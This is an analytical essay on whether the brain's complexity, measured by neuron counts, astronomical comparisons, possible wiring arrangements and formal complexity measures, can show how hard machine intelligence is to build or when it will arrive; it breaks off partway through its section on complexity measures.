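# The complexity of the brain as an argument about machine intelligence

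## The argument from the brain's complexity and the forecasts it is used for

In the argument from complexity, people use the complexity of the human brain to judge whether, or when, machines can match human intelligence. The argument is usually made by sceptics, who say that the brain is the most complex object anyone knows of, so a machine that equals it is impossible or very far off. Others also reason from the brain but conclude that machine intelligence is close, or even that its arrival date can be worked out from the brain's size. In this debate, machine intelligence means an artificial system that can do most of the intellectual work people do, however it works internally.

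### Brains, artificial networks and bits

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other neurons and fires a brief electrical pulse if enough signals arrive together. The pulse affects other neurons through junctions called synapses. Synapses differ in strength, so the same pulse may bring one neuron much closer to firing and barely affect another. Much of learning consists of changes in these strengths. A human brain has about 100 trillion synapses.

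An artificial neural network is a mathematical imitation of this arrangement. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) traces the idea to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as a logic device that is either on or off, and argued that a network of such devices could perform simple calculations. A modern artificial neuron takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function:

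output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is an offset, and f is a function that might turn every negative sum into zero. The weights and offsets are the network's parameters. A weight is roughly comparable to the strength of a synapse, which is why people compare parameter counts with synapse counts. The comparison is loose, though. According to Quanta Magazine, a network needs five to eight layers of artificial neurons to match the complexity of one biological neuron.

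The parameters are set by training, not written by hand, and they start at random values. A program runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and works out for every parameter whether a small increase would raise or lower the error. It then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the process an enormous number of times. The method for assigning the error to individual parameters is backpropagation, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues popularised in 1986. Backpropagation works very well, but scientists generally doubt that brains learn this way, as the Royal Society of Biology's *AI versus the human brain* points out.

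Comparisons between brains and machines often use bits. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice. Each additional bit doubles the number of possibilities, so n bits can distinguish 2ⁿ of them. Eight bits (a byte) can distinguish 256 possibilities, and 20 bits about a million. The numbers are so large that people often compare only their orders of magnitude (factors of ten). A hundred trillion is 10¹⁴, and an estimate off by two orders of magnitude is wrong by a factor of a hundred.

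### "The most complex object in the known universe"

People usually credit this phrase to the neuroscientist Christof Koch. WFDD's *Decoding 'the Most Complex Object in the Universe'* quotes him using the exact phrase, and the host of Science Friday introduced him with a nearly identical one in 2013, when he was chief scientific officer of the Allen Institute for Brain Science.

The sentiment dates back to at least 1985, when Marian Diamond and Arnold Scheibel called the brain "the most complex mass of protoplasm on earth-perhaps even in our galaxy", according to a collection of quotations at the University of Washington. In 1992 James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, called it "the most complex thing we have yet discovered in our universe". Some writers qualified the claim. In 1998 the biologist Edward O. Wilson called the brain the most complex object known in the universe,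 "known, that is, to itself". In 2005 Steven Rose made an exception for the society that six billion brains form together.

None of these remarks includes a measurement, and they do not all refer to the same object. In a 2012 Scientific American interview, *Christof Koch on Free Will*, Koch called the mammalian cerebral cortex the most complex piece of organised matter. Mice also have a cerebral cortex, so this version of the claim does not separate human brains from mouse brains and can hardly serve as a measure of how hard human intelligence is to match.

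### The sceptical argument and its optimistic relatives

Written out, the sceptical argument runs as follows:

1. The human brain is extremely complex.
2. A machine of equal intelligence must have comparable complexity.
3. People cannot build anything that complex, or can build it only very slowly.

Therefore machine intelligence is impossible, or far off.

People who make this argument usually present evidence that the brain is complex and leave the reader to infer the rest. In a post that spread on X in February 2026, for example, the commentator Aakash Gupta described how researchers at Harvard and Google spent ten years mapping one cubic millimetre of human brain. They cut the tissue into 5,000 slices, imaged it for 326 days and collected 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes) of data. Gupta wrote that this should "mass-humble every AI lab on the planet". Business Today's *How 1.4 Petabytes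 of data from a brain speck can ‘mass humble’* also relays the extrapolation to a whole brain, which comes to a million times as much data. These numbers support only the premise that the brain is complex, and only indirectly, since 1.4 petabytes is the size of the microscope data, not of anything the tissue stores. They are irrelevant to whether an AI lab needs to reproduce that tissue.

More careful versions of the argument date back to at least 2005, when Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and one of the best-known forecasters of machine intelligence, answered what he called the "criticism from the complexity of neural processing" in *The Singularity Is Near*. He drew this criticism from two scientists. Thomas Ray had argued that nobody can separate the brain's information processing from its life support, because the blood that feeds the brain also carries hormones that take part in the processing,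 and the membrane that encloses a neuron also carries its signals. The neuroscientist Anthony Bell had argued that molecular processes inside and around the neuron constantly alter how it responds, so the neuron is not a self-contained computing unit. More recently, Olkowski's *The brain is not a computer* makes a similar philosophical argument that the brain's signalling is too chemically complex and too entangled with the body to reduce to binary logic.

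Kurzweil replied that mathematical models can capture all of these effects, and that a model need only be close enough for the purpose at hand. The second point matters more. Ray concluded that a metal computer could never "precisely and exactly" copy the function of a brain. Even if Ray was right, he would need a separate argument for the premise about comparable complexity, that a machine must copy a brain to do what people do. His examples do not support that premise.

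Optimists also argue from the brain, in two ways. The first argument is that a short stretch of DNA directs the building of a brain (tens of millions of bytes, by Kurzweil's estimate), so the underlying design must be fairly simple, and engineers should be able to find it or something like it before long. The second is that the brain has a limited number of parts, each doing a limited number of things per second, while computers improve at a fairly steady rate. Optimists extend that trend and predict machine intelligence on the date when computers match the brain's capacity.

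The sceptic and the optimists all assume that they can measure how hard machine intelligence is to build by some quantity taken from the brain, whether its intricacy, the length of its genome or its number of synapses. They usually don't defend this assumption, and they disagree mostly about which quantity to use.

### Possible, feasible, or soon

"Machines will never match the brain" and "machines won't match the brain by 2040" are very different claims, and arguments from complexity tend to slide between them. It helps to keep three conclusions apart:

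- Machine intelligence is possible in principle: no law of physics or logic forbids it.
- It is feasible with known methods: more work along existing lines would produce it.
- It is likely by a given date.

Someone can accept that an achievement is possible and still reject a forecast of when it will happen. Koch took roughly this position on brain science. In the 2012 interview, he compared the belief that anyone would understand even a mouse's brain within a decade to the belief that the rapture is imminent, but he expected science to explain consciousness eventually.

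Koch was probably referring to *Modular Biological Complexity* (Koch, 2012), his article in *Science* that year, in which he objected to forecasts that computers would fully simulate a human brain within ten years. He argued that living systems have huge numbers of dissimilar components, and that fully understanding such a system would require probing a large fraction of their interactions. According to Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain*, he estimated that this would take some 10 million years for a system of two million components, unless the components fall into modules that researchers can treat as units. His argument is about how soon brains can be understood and simulated. It counts against machine intelligence only if building an intelligent machine requires such an understanding. The same condition applies to Paul Allen and Mark Greaves's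 "complexity brake", the claim that natural systems get harder to understand the more people learn about them, which Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*.

*How We're Predicting AI*, a study of AI forecasts by Armstrong and Sotala (2012), offers a useful way to test claims of outright impossibility, which is to ask what observable event the claim rules out. Its example is a proof that no intelligence can perform better than average in every possible circumstance. Such a proof does not rule out a program that outperforms every human in every situation a human will ever meet. Ray's claim is similarly limited, since it rules out only an exact copy.

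Claims about dates are also weak because they depend on what counts as arrival. In 2026 Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said he was "70 to 80%" of the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term close in meaning to machine intelligence. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker NVIDIA thought AGI had already arrived, but for him an AI agent that created one briefly viral, billion-dollar app would be enough. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejected the premise that AGI was close. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* collects these views, which differ at least as much about the definition of AGI as about the machines.

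### Why people find the argument persuasive

The argument is appealing partly because the brain is the only known example of general intelligence. With only one example, it is hard to tell which of the brain's features intelligence requires and which are accidents of evolution, so treating them all as required seems cautious. The neurologist Richard Restak went further in 1991, arguing that because nothing in the known universe resembles the brain, there will never be a model of it.

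The physicist Emerson Pugh is often quoted as saying that if the brain were simple enough for people to understand, they would be too simple to understand it. When something like a bridge or a clock is hard to understand, it is reasonable to expect that it will be hard to build. The connection is weaker for a neural network, because the engineers who train it specify a procedure and never have to understand what each parameter ends up doing.

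Large numbers are impressive, but Gerald Fischbach argued in *Scientific American* in 1992 that the number of neurons could not account for the brain's complexity. The brain has about as many neurons as the Milky Way has stars, he noted, but a liver has perhaps 100 million cells, and a thousand livers "do not add up to a rich inner life". Claims about machines' power deserve the same suspicion. Burnett (2025), in *This article is more powerful than the human brain*, responded to a report that Meta planned an AI "more powerful than the human brain" by observing that anything can be more powerful than anything if nobody cares about the specifics.

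### How the forecasts have fared

Armstrong and Sotala worked from a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint where the forecaster had given a range. The years vary widely, and predictions are often fifty years apart. They also cluster at a similar distance from when each prediction was made, with 34 of the 95 falling 16 to 25 years later. The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed the same clustering, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because a prediction could only have failed by then if its date was fairly near. The data did not support the popular theory that forecasters place AI just before their own deaths. Only 12 of the 55 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

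The study's most quoted finding was that experts predict no differently from non-experts. That finding rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public dataset had no column for expertise. The two had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", which is a fact about how the forecaster justified it. Several people, Kurzweil among them, appeared on both sides of the supposed divide. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made the error, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by the forecaster's actual field:

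| Forecasters | AI 10–25 years ahead | AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

People who work directly on AGI are the most optimistic of the groups, although Armstrong warned that the data are very sparse. Every group except "others" still tends to favour dates 10 to 25 years away.

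Forecasts of the first human-level AI are likely to be poor anyway. Experts judge well when tasks repeat and they quickly learn whether they were right, and neither condition holds here. Forecasters have also erred in both directions. In a talk on the study, Armstrong contrasted the 1956 Dartmouth conference, whose participants expected something near AGI from a few months' work, with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who claimed nine years later that AI had nearly reached its limit.

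Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between grind and insight is the most useful part of their study for arguments that start from the brain. Grind is progress that comes from more money and more work of a familiar kind, and people forecast it fairly well. Insight is a new idea, and hardly anyone can predict when one will come. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem from 1859, whose age suggested to them that a solution was probably not imminent.

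Forecasts from the brain's size assume that steady effort will produce machine intelligence without new insights. Armstrong and Sotala call them "Moore's law hence AI", after the long-running trend towards more transistors on a chip. These forecasts predict that AI will arrive when computers match the brain's number of operations per second, neurons or synapses. Such a calculation can at best give the year in which computers will have the brain's capacity. To predict machine intelligence from it, the forecaster also has to show that no new insight is needed, and Armstrong and Sotala found that this step was often missing. Sceptics who infer a distant date from the brain's complexity similarly have to show that new insights are needed and will be slow to come.

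## Comparing the brain with stars, galaxies and atoms

People who want to convey the brain's complexity usually compare it with something astronomical. Some say that the brain has as many neurons as the galaxy has stars, which is roughly true but has no bearing on intelligence. Others count possible arrangements, and say that neurons could connect in more ways than the universe has particles. This is true, but a pack of 59 cards can also be ordered in more ways than the universe has particles.

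### Counting neurons

Researchers usually estimate the number of neurons in a brain with a method called the isotropic fractionator, since they can't count them one by one. They cut the brain into blocks, grind each block in detergent to free the cell nuclei, and stir the liquid until the nuclei spread evenly. They then stain the nuclei with a dye that binds to DNA, count those in a tiny drop, and scale up to the full volume. A second stain, for a protein that most neurons carry, shows what share of the nuclei came from neurons.

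In 2009 this method produced the familiar figure of 86 billion neurons. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, went back to the data behind it. Earlier estimates had ranged from 3 billion in 1895 to a trillion in 1981, before the field settled on 100 billion without any clear source. The 86 billion does have a source, but it rests on only four brains, all of them male. Their average was 86.1 billion, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much the brains differed) of 8.1 billion. The average of so small a sample can easily miss the average of the whole population, so Goriely calculated a 95% confidence interval:

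mean ± t × s/√n

Here n is the number of brains, s is the standard deviation, and t is a factor that grows as the sample shrinks. For four brains, t is about 3.18, which makes the margin 13 billion and puts the male average between 73 and 99 billion.

Another group had used the same method on five female brains. Their average was 67.3 billion neurons, with an interval of 61 to 73 billion, which barely reaches the male interval. Goriely found no good explanation for the gap. The male brains were heavier on average, but within the female sample the second-lightest brain had the most neurons. The women were older, but the cortex seems to lose very few neurons in normal ageing. There is also no evidence that male and female brains of the same weight differ systematically. The two laboratories may have made different errors that neither noticed.

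Roberto Lent, whose group counted the neurons in the female brains, disagreed with Goriely's conclusion and defended the usual figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (Lent, 2025). He also stressed how difficult it is to study human brains after death. The dispute hardly matters to the argument from complexity, because 61 billion and 99 billion are the same order of magnitude and nobody's conclusion about machines depends on which is closer to the true count.

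### Stars, blood cells and elephants

The number of stars in the Milky Way is even less certain. Howell and Pultarova (2022), in *How many stars are in the Milky Way?*, cite Jos de Bruijne of the European Space Agency (ESA) for a range of 100 to 400 billion. The University of Arizona's *How Many Stars Are in The Milky Way?* (2025) puts the number at about 100 billion. Most of the count is extrapolated, since ESA's Gaia spacecraft has observed about two billion of these stars, according to ESA's *How many stars are there in the Universe*. Red dwarfs, the most common stars, are among the hardest to see. Astronomers estimate the galaxy's mass from its rotation, then work out how much of that mass is stars. One astronomer whom Howell and Pultarova interviewed guessed about 3%.

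The Milky Way has between about one and several times as many stars as a brain has neurons. The neuroscientist Gerald Edelman (2004) said in an interview, *Neural Darwinism*, that the brain's cells far outnumber "the stars in the sky". That is true of the few thousand stars visible without a telescope, but the observable universe has far more stars than a brain has cells, roughly 10²² by the University of Arizona's estimate.

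Even an exact match in numbers would mean little, as Fischbach argued with his example of a thousand livers. Blood is a stronger example. A litre of it contains about 5 trillion red cells, according to Goriely. That is more than 50 times the number of neurons in a brain and at least 12 times the number of stars in the Milky Way, yet nobody thinks that a litre of blood is more complex than a brain or harder to imitate. Counting synapses instead doesn't help. The brain's hundred trillion synapses outnumber the Milky Way's stars, but a tablespoon of water holds about 6 × 10²³ molecules, or six billion for every synapse.

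The obvious reply is that red blood cells are nearly identical and work separately, while neurons differ from each other and form circuits. This is a good reply, but accepting it means abandoning the comparison with stars, which don't form circuits either. If the brain is special because of its organisation, counting its parts doesn't measure what makes it special.

Comparing brains with other brains is fairer because the parts are of the same type. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted the neurons of one adult male African elephant and found 257 billion, about three times the human number. Of these, 97.5% were in the cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. The elephant may need so many to handle signals from its trunk, or to communicate with very low sounds. Its cerebral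 cortex was more than twice as heavy as a human's but had only 5.6 billion neurons, compared with about 16 billion in ours.

Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues concluded that the number of neurons in the cortex is a better guide to intelligence than the total number in the brain, which is much higher in elephants than in people. Whales seemed to contradict this, because older estimates gave the pilot whale more than 37 billion cortical neurons. Those estimates used stereology, which extrapolates from counts in thin slices of tissue. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, used the isotropic fractionator on half the brain of one minke whale and doubled the result. The brain weighed about twice as much as a human one but had only 57 billion neurons, 94% of them in the cerebellum. The cortex had 3.2 billion, a quarter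 of the earlier stereological estimate of 12.8 billion for the species.

The cortical count may therefore be a reasonable guide to intelligence among mammals, although the evidence from the largest brains comes from very few animals and one method of counting. The count works as a guide only because mammalian brains share so much of their design, so engineers can't use it to work out how many parts a machine of a different design would need.

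### The brain and the cosmic web

Some researchers have looked for a resemblance in structure rather than numbers. Galaxies gather along filaments, with dense clusters where the filaments meet and nearly empty voids between them. Astronomers call this arrangement the cosmic web, and pictures of it look much like microscope images of neurons.

In *The Quantitative Comparison Between the Neuronal Network and the Cosmic Web* (2020), the astrophysicist Franco Vazza and the neurosurgeon Alberto Feletti tried to measure the resemblance between the two. They used small samples of human cerebral cortex and cerebellum that surgeons had removed to reach tumours underneath. They cut the tissue into slices four thousandths of a millimetre thick, stained the protein filaments inside the neurons, and photographed the slices at three magnifications. For the cosmic web, they took 12 slices from a computer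 simulation of a cube of space about 330 million light-years across.

They started with power spectra. A power spectrum gives how much an image varies at each feature size, so an image of fine gravel has most of its power at small sizes and one of rolling hills at large sizes. At the highest magnification, the spectrum of the cerebellum between 0.01 and 1.6 millimetres closely followed the spectrum of dark matter between about 3 and 330 million light-years. Clouds, tree branches and turbulent water had noticeably straighter spectra.

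The match is partly a result of choices that Vazza and Feletti made. After a preliminary look at the two sets of curves, they aligned them so that 1.6 millimetres of brain corresponded to 330 million light-years of space. At sizes above one or two millimetres, the brain's spectrum was steeper than the cosmic one, so they concentrated on the highest magnification, where the match was good. They did not examine the clouds and branches over their full range of sizes. They also point out that images with quite different shapes can have similar power spectra.

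Their other test treated both systems as networks. They took the brightest spots in each image as nodes and linked any two nodes that lay within a fixed distance of each other, 16 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) in the brain and about 4 million light-years in space. They then measured three properties:

- The average number of links per node was 3.8 to 4.1 in the cosmic web, 1.9 to 3.7 in the cerebellum and 4.6 to 5.4 in the cortex.
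- The clustering coefficient is the fraction of a node's neighbours that are also linked to each other. Its most common values lay between about 0.1 and 0.4 in all the networks, while a network of the same size with random links would have at most 0.002.
- Degree centrality is a node's number of links divided by the number of other nodes. Vazza and Feletti reported values three to four orders of magnitude above those of random networks.

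These links represent proximity, not neural connections, and Vazza and Feletti acknowledge that their procedure "does not consider the true neural connectivity". Proximity is a reasonable basis for linking galaxies, because their interactions depend on distance. But the fibres that carry a neuron's output are often several millimetres long, a hundred times the linking distance or more, so the analysis leaves out the long-range connections that make the brain a network.

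Linking by proximity also produces clustering by itself, because two dots that are both close to a third are probably close to each other. For dots scattered at random over a large sheet of paper and linked in this way, the clustering coefficient is about 0.59, which is higher than the typical values for the brain or the cosmic web. Networks with random links were therefore the wrong baseline. The result for degree centrality is weaker still, because its average depends only on the number of nodes and the number of links. A random network with the same numbers of both must have the same average.

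Other parts of the comparison are looser. Vazza and Feletti observe that about three quarters of the brain is water and about three quarters of the universe is dark energy, and that both seem to play a passive role, but most soft tissue is largely water. They compare the number of neurons with the number of galaxies at least as massive as the Milky Way, up to 50 billion, although they put the total number of galaxies at 2.6 trillion. They also compare the brain's estimated memory with Vazza's measurement of the universe in bits, which depends on a particular definition of complexity. The University of Bologna's *Does the human brain resemble the Universe?* later publicised the study but gave 69 billion as the number of neurons in the whole brain, which is the paper's number for the cerebellum alone.

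One of the paper's reviewers, the astrophysicist Mark Neyrinck, had already worked on the same comparison for an art exhibition. Neyrinck, Elul and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Connections Between Cosmos & Mind Through Six Interactive Art Installations*, point out that blood vessels, fungi, road traffic and the internet have similar visual features. They also note that neurons have definite boundaries and send signals in one direction, from input to output, while the cosmic web has no such direction and is far too large to be a pathway for communication. One of the exhibition's teams, which included an astrophysicist and a neuroscientist, decided that the differences "greatly superseded the similarities".

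Researchers continue to make the comparison. *AI-Assisted Geometric Analysis of Cultured Neuronal Networks* (2025) reports clustering coefficients of roughly 0.4 to 0.6 for both neurons grown in a dish and the cosmic web. In *Emergence of Complex Web Structures*, Kitaura (2026) gives a general account of how such webs form, which does not assume that they share a small-scale mechanism. Kitaura suggests that the account may apply to systems as different as brains, evaporating droplets and the spacing of trees.

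If Kitaura is right, web-like structure is common and has little to do with thinking. It doesn't support scepticism about machine intelligence, because a property that brains share with galaxies can't be what makes brains intelligent. A computer program also generated the cosmic web in Vazza and Feletti's study, so computers can evidently reproduce at least this kind of complexity.

### More connections than particles

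In the same 2004 interview, Edelman said that the number of possible connections among brain cells "exceeds the number of particles in the universe". Taken literally, this is false, because even if each of 86 billion neurons could connect to every other, there would be fewer than 10²² possible connections. Edelman evidently meant the number of ways to combine connections, as he had in a 1992 book quoted by Today in Science History. In the book, he estimated that the cortex has a million billion connections and called the number of possible combinations "hyperastronomical". He described that number as a ten followed by millions of zeros, compared with about 10⁸⁰ positively charged particles in the known universe. In a recorded interview with Web of Stories, he gave the figures as a million zeros and 10⁸³ particles.

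The idea predates Edelman's use of it. In Asimov's novel *Pebble in the Sky* (1950), a scientist explains that the brain contains about 10²⁰ molecules of "neuroprotein", and that the number of ways they could combine is the factorial of 10²⁰. (The factorial of n is n × (n − 1) × … × 1, the number of ways to put n objects in order.) The scientist adds that if every electron and proton became a universe, and every electron and proton in those universes became a universe too, the total number of particles would still be nothing by comparison.

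These numbers describe the size of the brain's state space, the set of all arrangements it could be in. Even very small systems have enormous state spaces, because each new part multiplies the number of possible arrangements. If the universe has 10⁸⁰ atoms, a string of 266 bits has more possible values than there are atoms, and the possible orderings of 59 different playing cards also outnumber them.

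Each of n neurons could send a connection to any of the other n − 1, so there are n(n − 1) possible one-way links. Each link is either present or absent, which gives 2 to the power n(n − 1) possible wiring diagrams. Seventeen neurons have 17 × 16 = 272 possible links, and therefore about 8 × 10^81 possible wiring diagrams, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe (roughly 10^80).

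| System | Independent choices | Possible arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| String of bits | 266 yes-or-no choices | 1.2 × 10⁸⁰ |
| Row of 59 different cards | 59, then 58, then 57 … | 1.4 × 10⁸⁰ |
| Wiring of 17 neurons | 272 possible links | 7.6 × 10⁸¹ |
| Wiring of 302 neurons | 90,902 possible links | about 10²⁷³⁶⁴ |

The last row is for *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. The number of its possible wiring diagrams has more than 27,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the universe has 81. If Edelman's comparison puts human intelligence out of reach, it also puts this worm's intelligence out of reach.

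The choice of particle count makes little difference. Edelman's larger figure, 10⁸³, is a thousand times the smaller one, but adding one neuron or two cards is enough to exceed it. Asimov's universes within universes would contain about 10²⁴⁰ particles, and 29 neurons have more possible wiring diagrams than that.

The basic error is to compare the number of possible arrangements of a brain with the number of things that exist. The atoms in the universe all exist at once, while a brain is in only one of its possible arrangements at a time. A fair comparison would count the same kind of thing on both sides. The brain's 10¹⁴ synapses are negligible next to the universe's 10⁸⁰ atoms. The brain must also have fewer possible arrangements than the universe, because every different arrangement of a brain is also a different arrangement of the universe, and the rest of the universe can vary too.

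The information needed to pick out one arrangement is closer to what a builder would need than the number of arrangements is. In bits, it is the base-2 logarithm of that number, which is far smaller. Picking one possibility out of 10⁸⁰ takes 266 bits, about as much as 34 characters of plain text. Picking one out of Edelman's ten followed by a million zeros takes about 3.3 million bits, or roughly 400 kilobytes. An uncompressed one-megapixel colour photograph takes 24 million bits. There are therefore vastly more possible photographs of that size than Edelman's number of possible brains, yet cameras can take them, so a huge number of possible arrangements does not by itself show that a machine is impossible.

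Edelman's number is probably far too low. If each of his million billion connections could only be on or off, the number of combinations would have about 300 trillion digits, not a million. The comparison sounds equally impressive with either number, which suggests that its effect doesn't depend on the number's actual size.

### Why a huge state space need not be searched

The best defence of these comparisons is that the number of possible wiring diagrams rules out exhaustive search. If only a tiny fraction of the diagrams would produce intelligence, engineers would have to find one of them, and they couldn't do it by trying them all. A computer that had tested a billion billion diagrams every second since the Big Bang would have got through about 4 × 10³⁵ by now, a negligible share of the 7.6 × 10⁸¹ possible for just 17 neurons.

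A large state space rules out only exhaustive search. A lock with 80 dials of ten digits each has 10⁸⁰ combinations. If the lock gives no sign until all 80 digits are right, a thief has no realistic chance of opening it. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, the thief needs at most ten tries per dial, or 800 in all. The second lock has the same state space but is easier to open because it gives feedback on partly correct answers.

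*Neuroscience*, a textbook chapter, calls the brain the most complex physical system "for many light-years in every direction". It also describes a small neural network trained with feedback to tell whether a sonar echo comes from an explosive mine or a rock. The network has 13 inputs, 7 units in the middle and 2 outputs, with 105 connections between them. If each connection could take only ten different strengths, the network would have 10¹⁰⁵ possible settings, far more than the number of atoms in the universe.

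The chapter's training procedure tries only a tiny fraction of these settings. It starts with small random connection strengths and gives the network a recorded echo. It then raises the strength of the first connection slightly and keeps the change if the output moves closer to the right answer. Otherwise it tries lowering the strength, and if that doesn't help either, it leaves the connection as it was. It repeats this for all 105 connections, then moves on to the next echo. With 100 recorded echoes, one full pass takes at most 21,000 trials, so a thousand passes would take at most 21 million. The trained network distinguished mines from rocks fairly reliably, and did almost as well on new echoes. Backpropagation is faster still, because it doesn't have to test the connections one at a time.

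Evolution does not try every arrangement either, because it starts from organisms that already survive and keeps the small changes that help them reproduce. The same chapter describes how an eye can develop through such changes. A patch of light-sensitive cells lets an animal react to a passing shadow. If the patch curves into a pit, the animal can also detect the direction of the light. A deeper pit with a narrow opening forms an image, and transparent tissue over the opening can become a lens. Each stage is useful to the animal, and all of them exist in living species. If there were no benefit until the eye was complete, the whole eye would have to be assembled by chance, as the thief with the silent lock would have to find the whole combination by chance.

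No two people have the same wiring, yet almost any human brain is capable of human intelligence, so the target of a search is a large region of the state space rather than a single point.

Edelman would have agreed with much of this. He theorized that brains develop by selection, as experience strengthens the circuits that fit an animal's surroundings and weakens those that don't. In the 2004 interview, he used the enormous number of possible connections to explain how much variety is available for selection. He did not use it to argue against machine intelligence, and said that machines "might become intelligent one day, perhaps even conscious", though they would not be human.

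Feedback is not always available, however. *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (2014) analyses how long evolution needs to find a genetic sequence with a new function. If most sequences are equally fit, selection cannot guide a population until it is near the target, and the expected time can grow exponentially with the length of the sequence. This can be true even if the population starts only a few mutations away, because random changes are more likely to move it away from the target than towards it. Even at three generations an hour, bacteria have had fewer than 100 trillion generations in 3.5 billion years, and a search time that grows exponentially soon exceeds that number.

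A sceptic could still argue that intelligence is like the silent lock, with no useful feedback along the way. The size of the state space is no evidence for this, because a lock has the same number of combinations whether or not its dials click. Formal claims that learning is intractable are meant to supply the missing argument, and they have to rely on assumptions about the task and the learner as well as on large numbers. Evolution is evidence against the strongest version of the sceptic's view, because animals with much simpler brains than ours already have some intelligence, and it is useful to them.

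## What complexity could mean and why its measures disagree

Neither the number of parts in a brain nor the number of their possible arrangements shows how hard a brain is to match, so the argument from complexity needs a better measure. Scientists have proposed dozens. The physicist Seth Lloyd spent a month in an MIT library collecting them from every field he could find, then gave a talk called "31 Measures of Complexity", named after an ice-cream company's 31 flavours (interview, The Jim Rutt Show, *Transcript of EP 249*). *Complexity is Just a Word!* puts his list at about three dozen and quotes his reply to a journalist who asked for a definition: "I can't define it for you, but I know it when I see it." *Measuring complexity* (Ladyman and Wiesner, 2019) observed that the list was still growing.

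Lloyd later sorted the measures under three questions: how hard is an object to describe, how hard is it to create, and how organised is it? The answers can differ greatly for the same object.

### How hard something is to describe

The engineer Claude Shannon devised his measure, now called Shannon entropy, for telephone and radio signals. It gives the average uncertainty about which of several possible messages will arrive:

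H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

The p's are the probabilities of the messages, and the result is in bits. A toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because an observer can usually guess the result. Entropy is a property of a source of messages, not of a single object, so a particular brain has no Shannon entropy until someone specifies which other brains it could have been, or which other states it could have been in, and how likely each possibility was.

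Kolmogorov complexity does apply to single objects. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object, or a description of it:

K(x) = length of the shortest program that prints x

A string of a billion ones has very low Kolmogorov complexity, because a one-line program can print it. A record of a billion coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a billion bits, because it contains no pattern that a program could use to shorten it. The choice of programming language hardly matters for long strings, since a program in one language can include a translator for another, which adds a fixed number of bits.

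No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity. If one could, an engineer could write a second program that goes through all strings in order of length, calculates the complexity of each, and prints the first one whose complexity exceeds a billion bits. The second program would be short, perhaps a few million bits including the first program, yet it would print a string that, by definition, needs a program of more than a billion bits. This is a contradiction, so the first program can't exist.

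Ordinary compression software gives an upper limit on a file's complexity, but the limit may be far too high. Such software would need about 3.3 billion bits to store a billion digits of pi because it finds no pattern in them, although a program of a few thousand bits can print them all. The physicist Murray Gell-Mann described the same difficulty in an interview with Web of Stories. Something that looks complicated may need a long description, or it may have a short one that takes a lot of computation to expand, and an observer sometimes can't tell which.

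Random sequences also have high Kolmogorov complexity, which conflicts with what most people mean by complexity. Vazza (2020), in *The Complexity and Information Content of Simulated Universes*, points out that a long enough sequence of random digits has higher Kolmogorov complexity than a symphony.

### How hard something is to create

The computer scientist Charles Bennett's logical depth measures running time instead of length. It is roughly the number of steps that the shortest program for an object takes to produce it. Since the very shortest program may be unusually slow, the usual definition allows a few extra bits, c:

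depth(x) = fewest steps taken by any program that prints x and is at most K(x) + c bits long

A billion ones and the results of a billion coin tosses are both shallow, because a program can print either with little calculation. The first billion digits of pi are deep, because the short program that generates them has to calculate for a long time.

Running time is an imperfect measure of complexity. Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, object that short programs can produce intricate patterns quickly, citing Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules switch the squares of a grid on and off. Logical depth is even harder to estimate than Kolmogorov complexity.

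Lloyd and his supervisor Heinz Pagels proposed a physical counterpart, thermodynamic depth, which counts the physical resources that went into making an object. By this measure a bacterium is very deep, since billions of years of evolution produced its metabolism. The physicist Rolf Landauer praised the idea as one of the few in the field that was "not conspicuously vacuous", according to the notebook *Complexity Measures*. Lloyd said in the interview that thermodynamic depth and Bennett's measure are essentially the same where both apply, but *Natural Complexity, Computational Complexity and Depth* (2011) finds no close relation between thermodynamic depth and its own version of logical depth, which is for computers that perform many steps at once.

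Either kind of depth measures the resources used by one route to an object. Evolution took billions of years to produce brains, but it was not directed toward producing them, and an engineer's route need not take the same resources.

### How organised something is

Gell-Mann and Lloyd define effective complexity as the length of a highly compressed description of an object's regularities, leaving out whatever is random or incidental. If E is the set of all objects that share the regularities of x, then:

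effective complexity of x = K(E)

Lloyd's example is the air in a room. Fully describing every molecule's motion would take about 10³⁰ bits, while describing the air's composition, temperature, pressure and flow, and how its molecules react, would take perhaps a hundred thousand.

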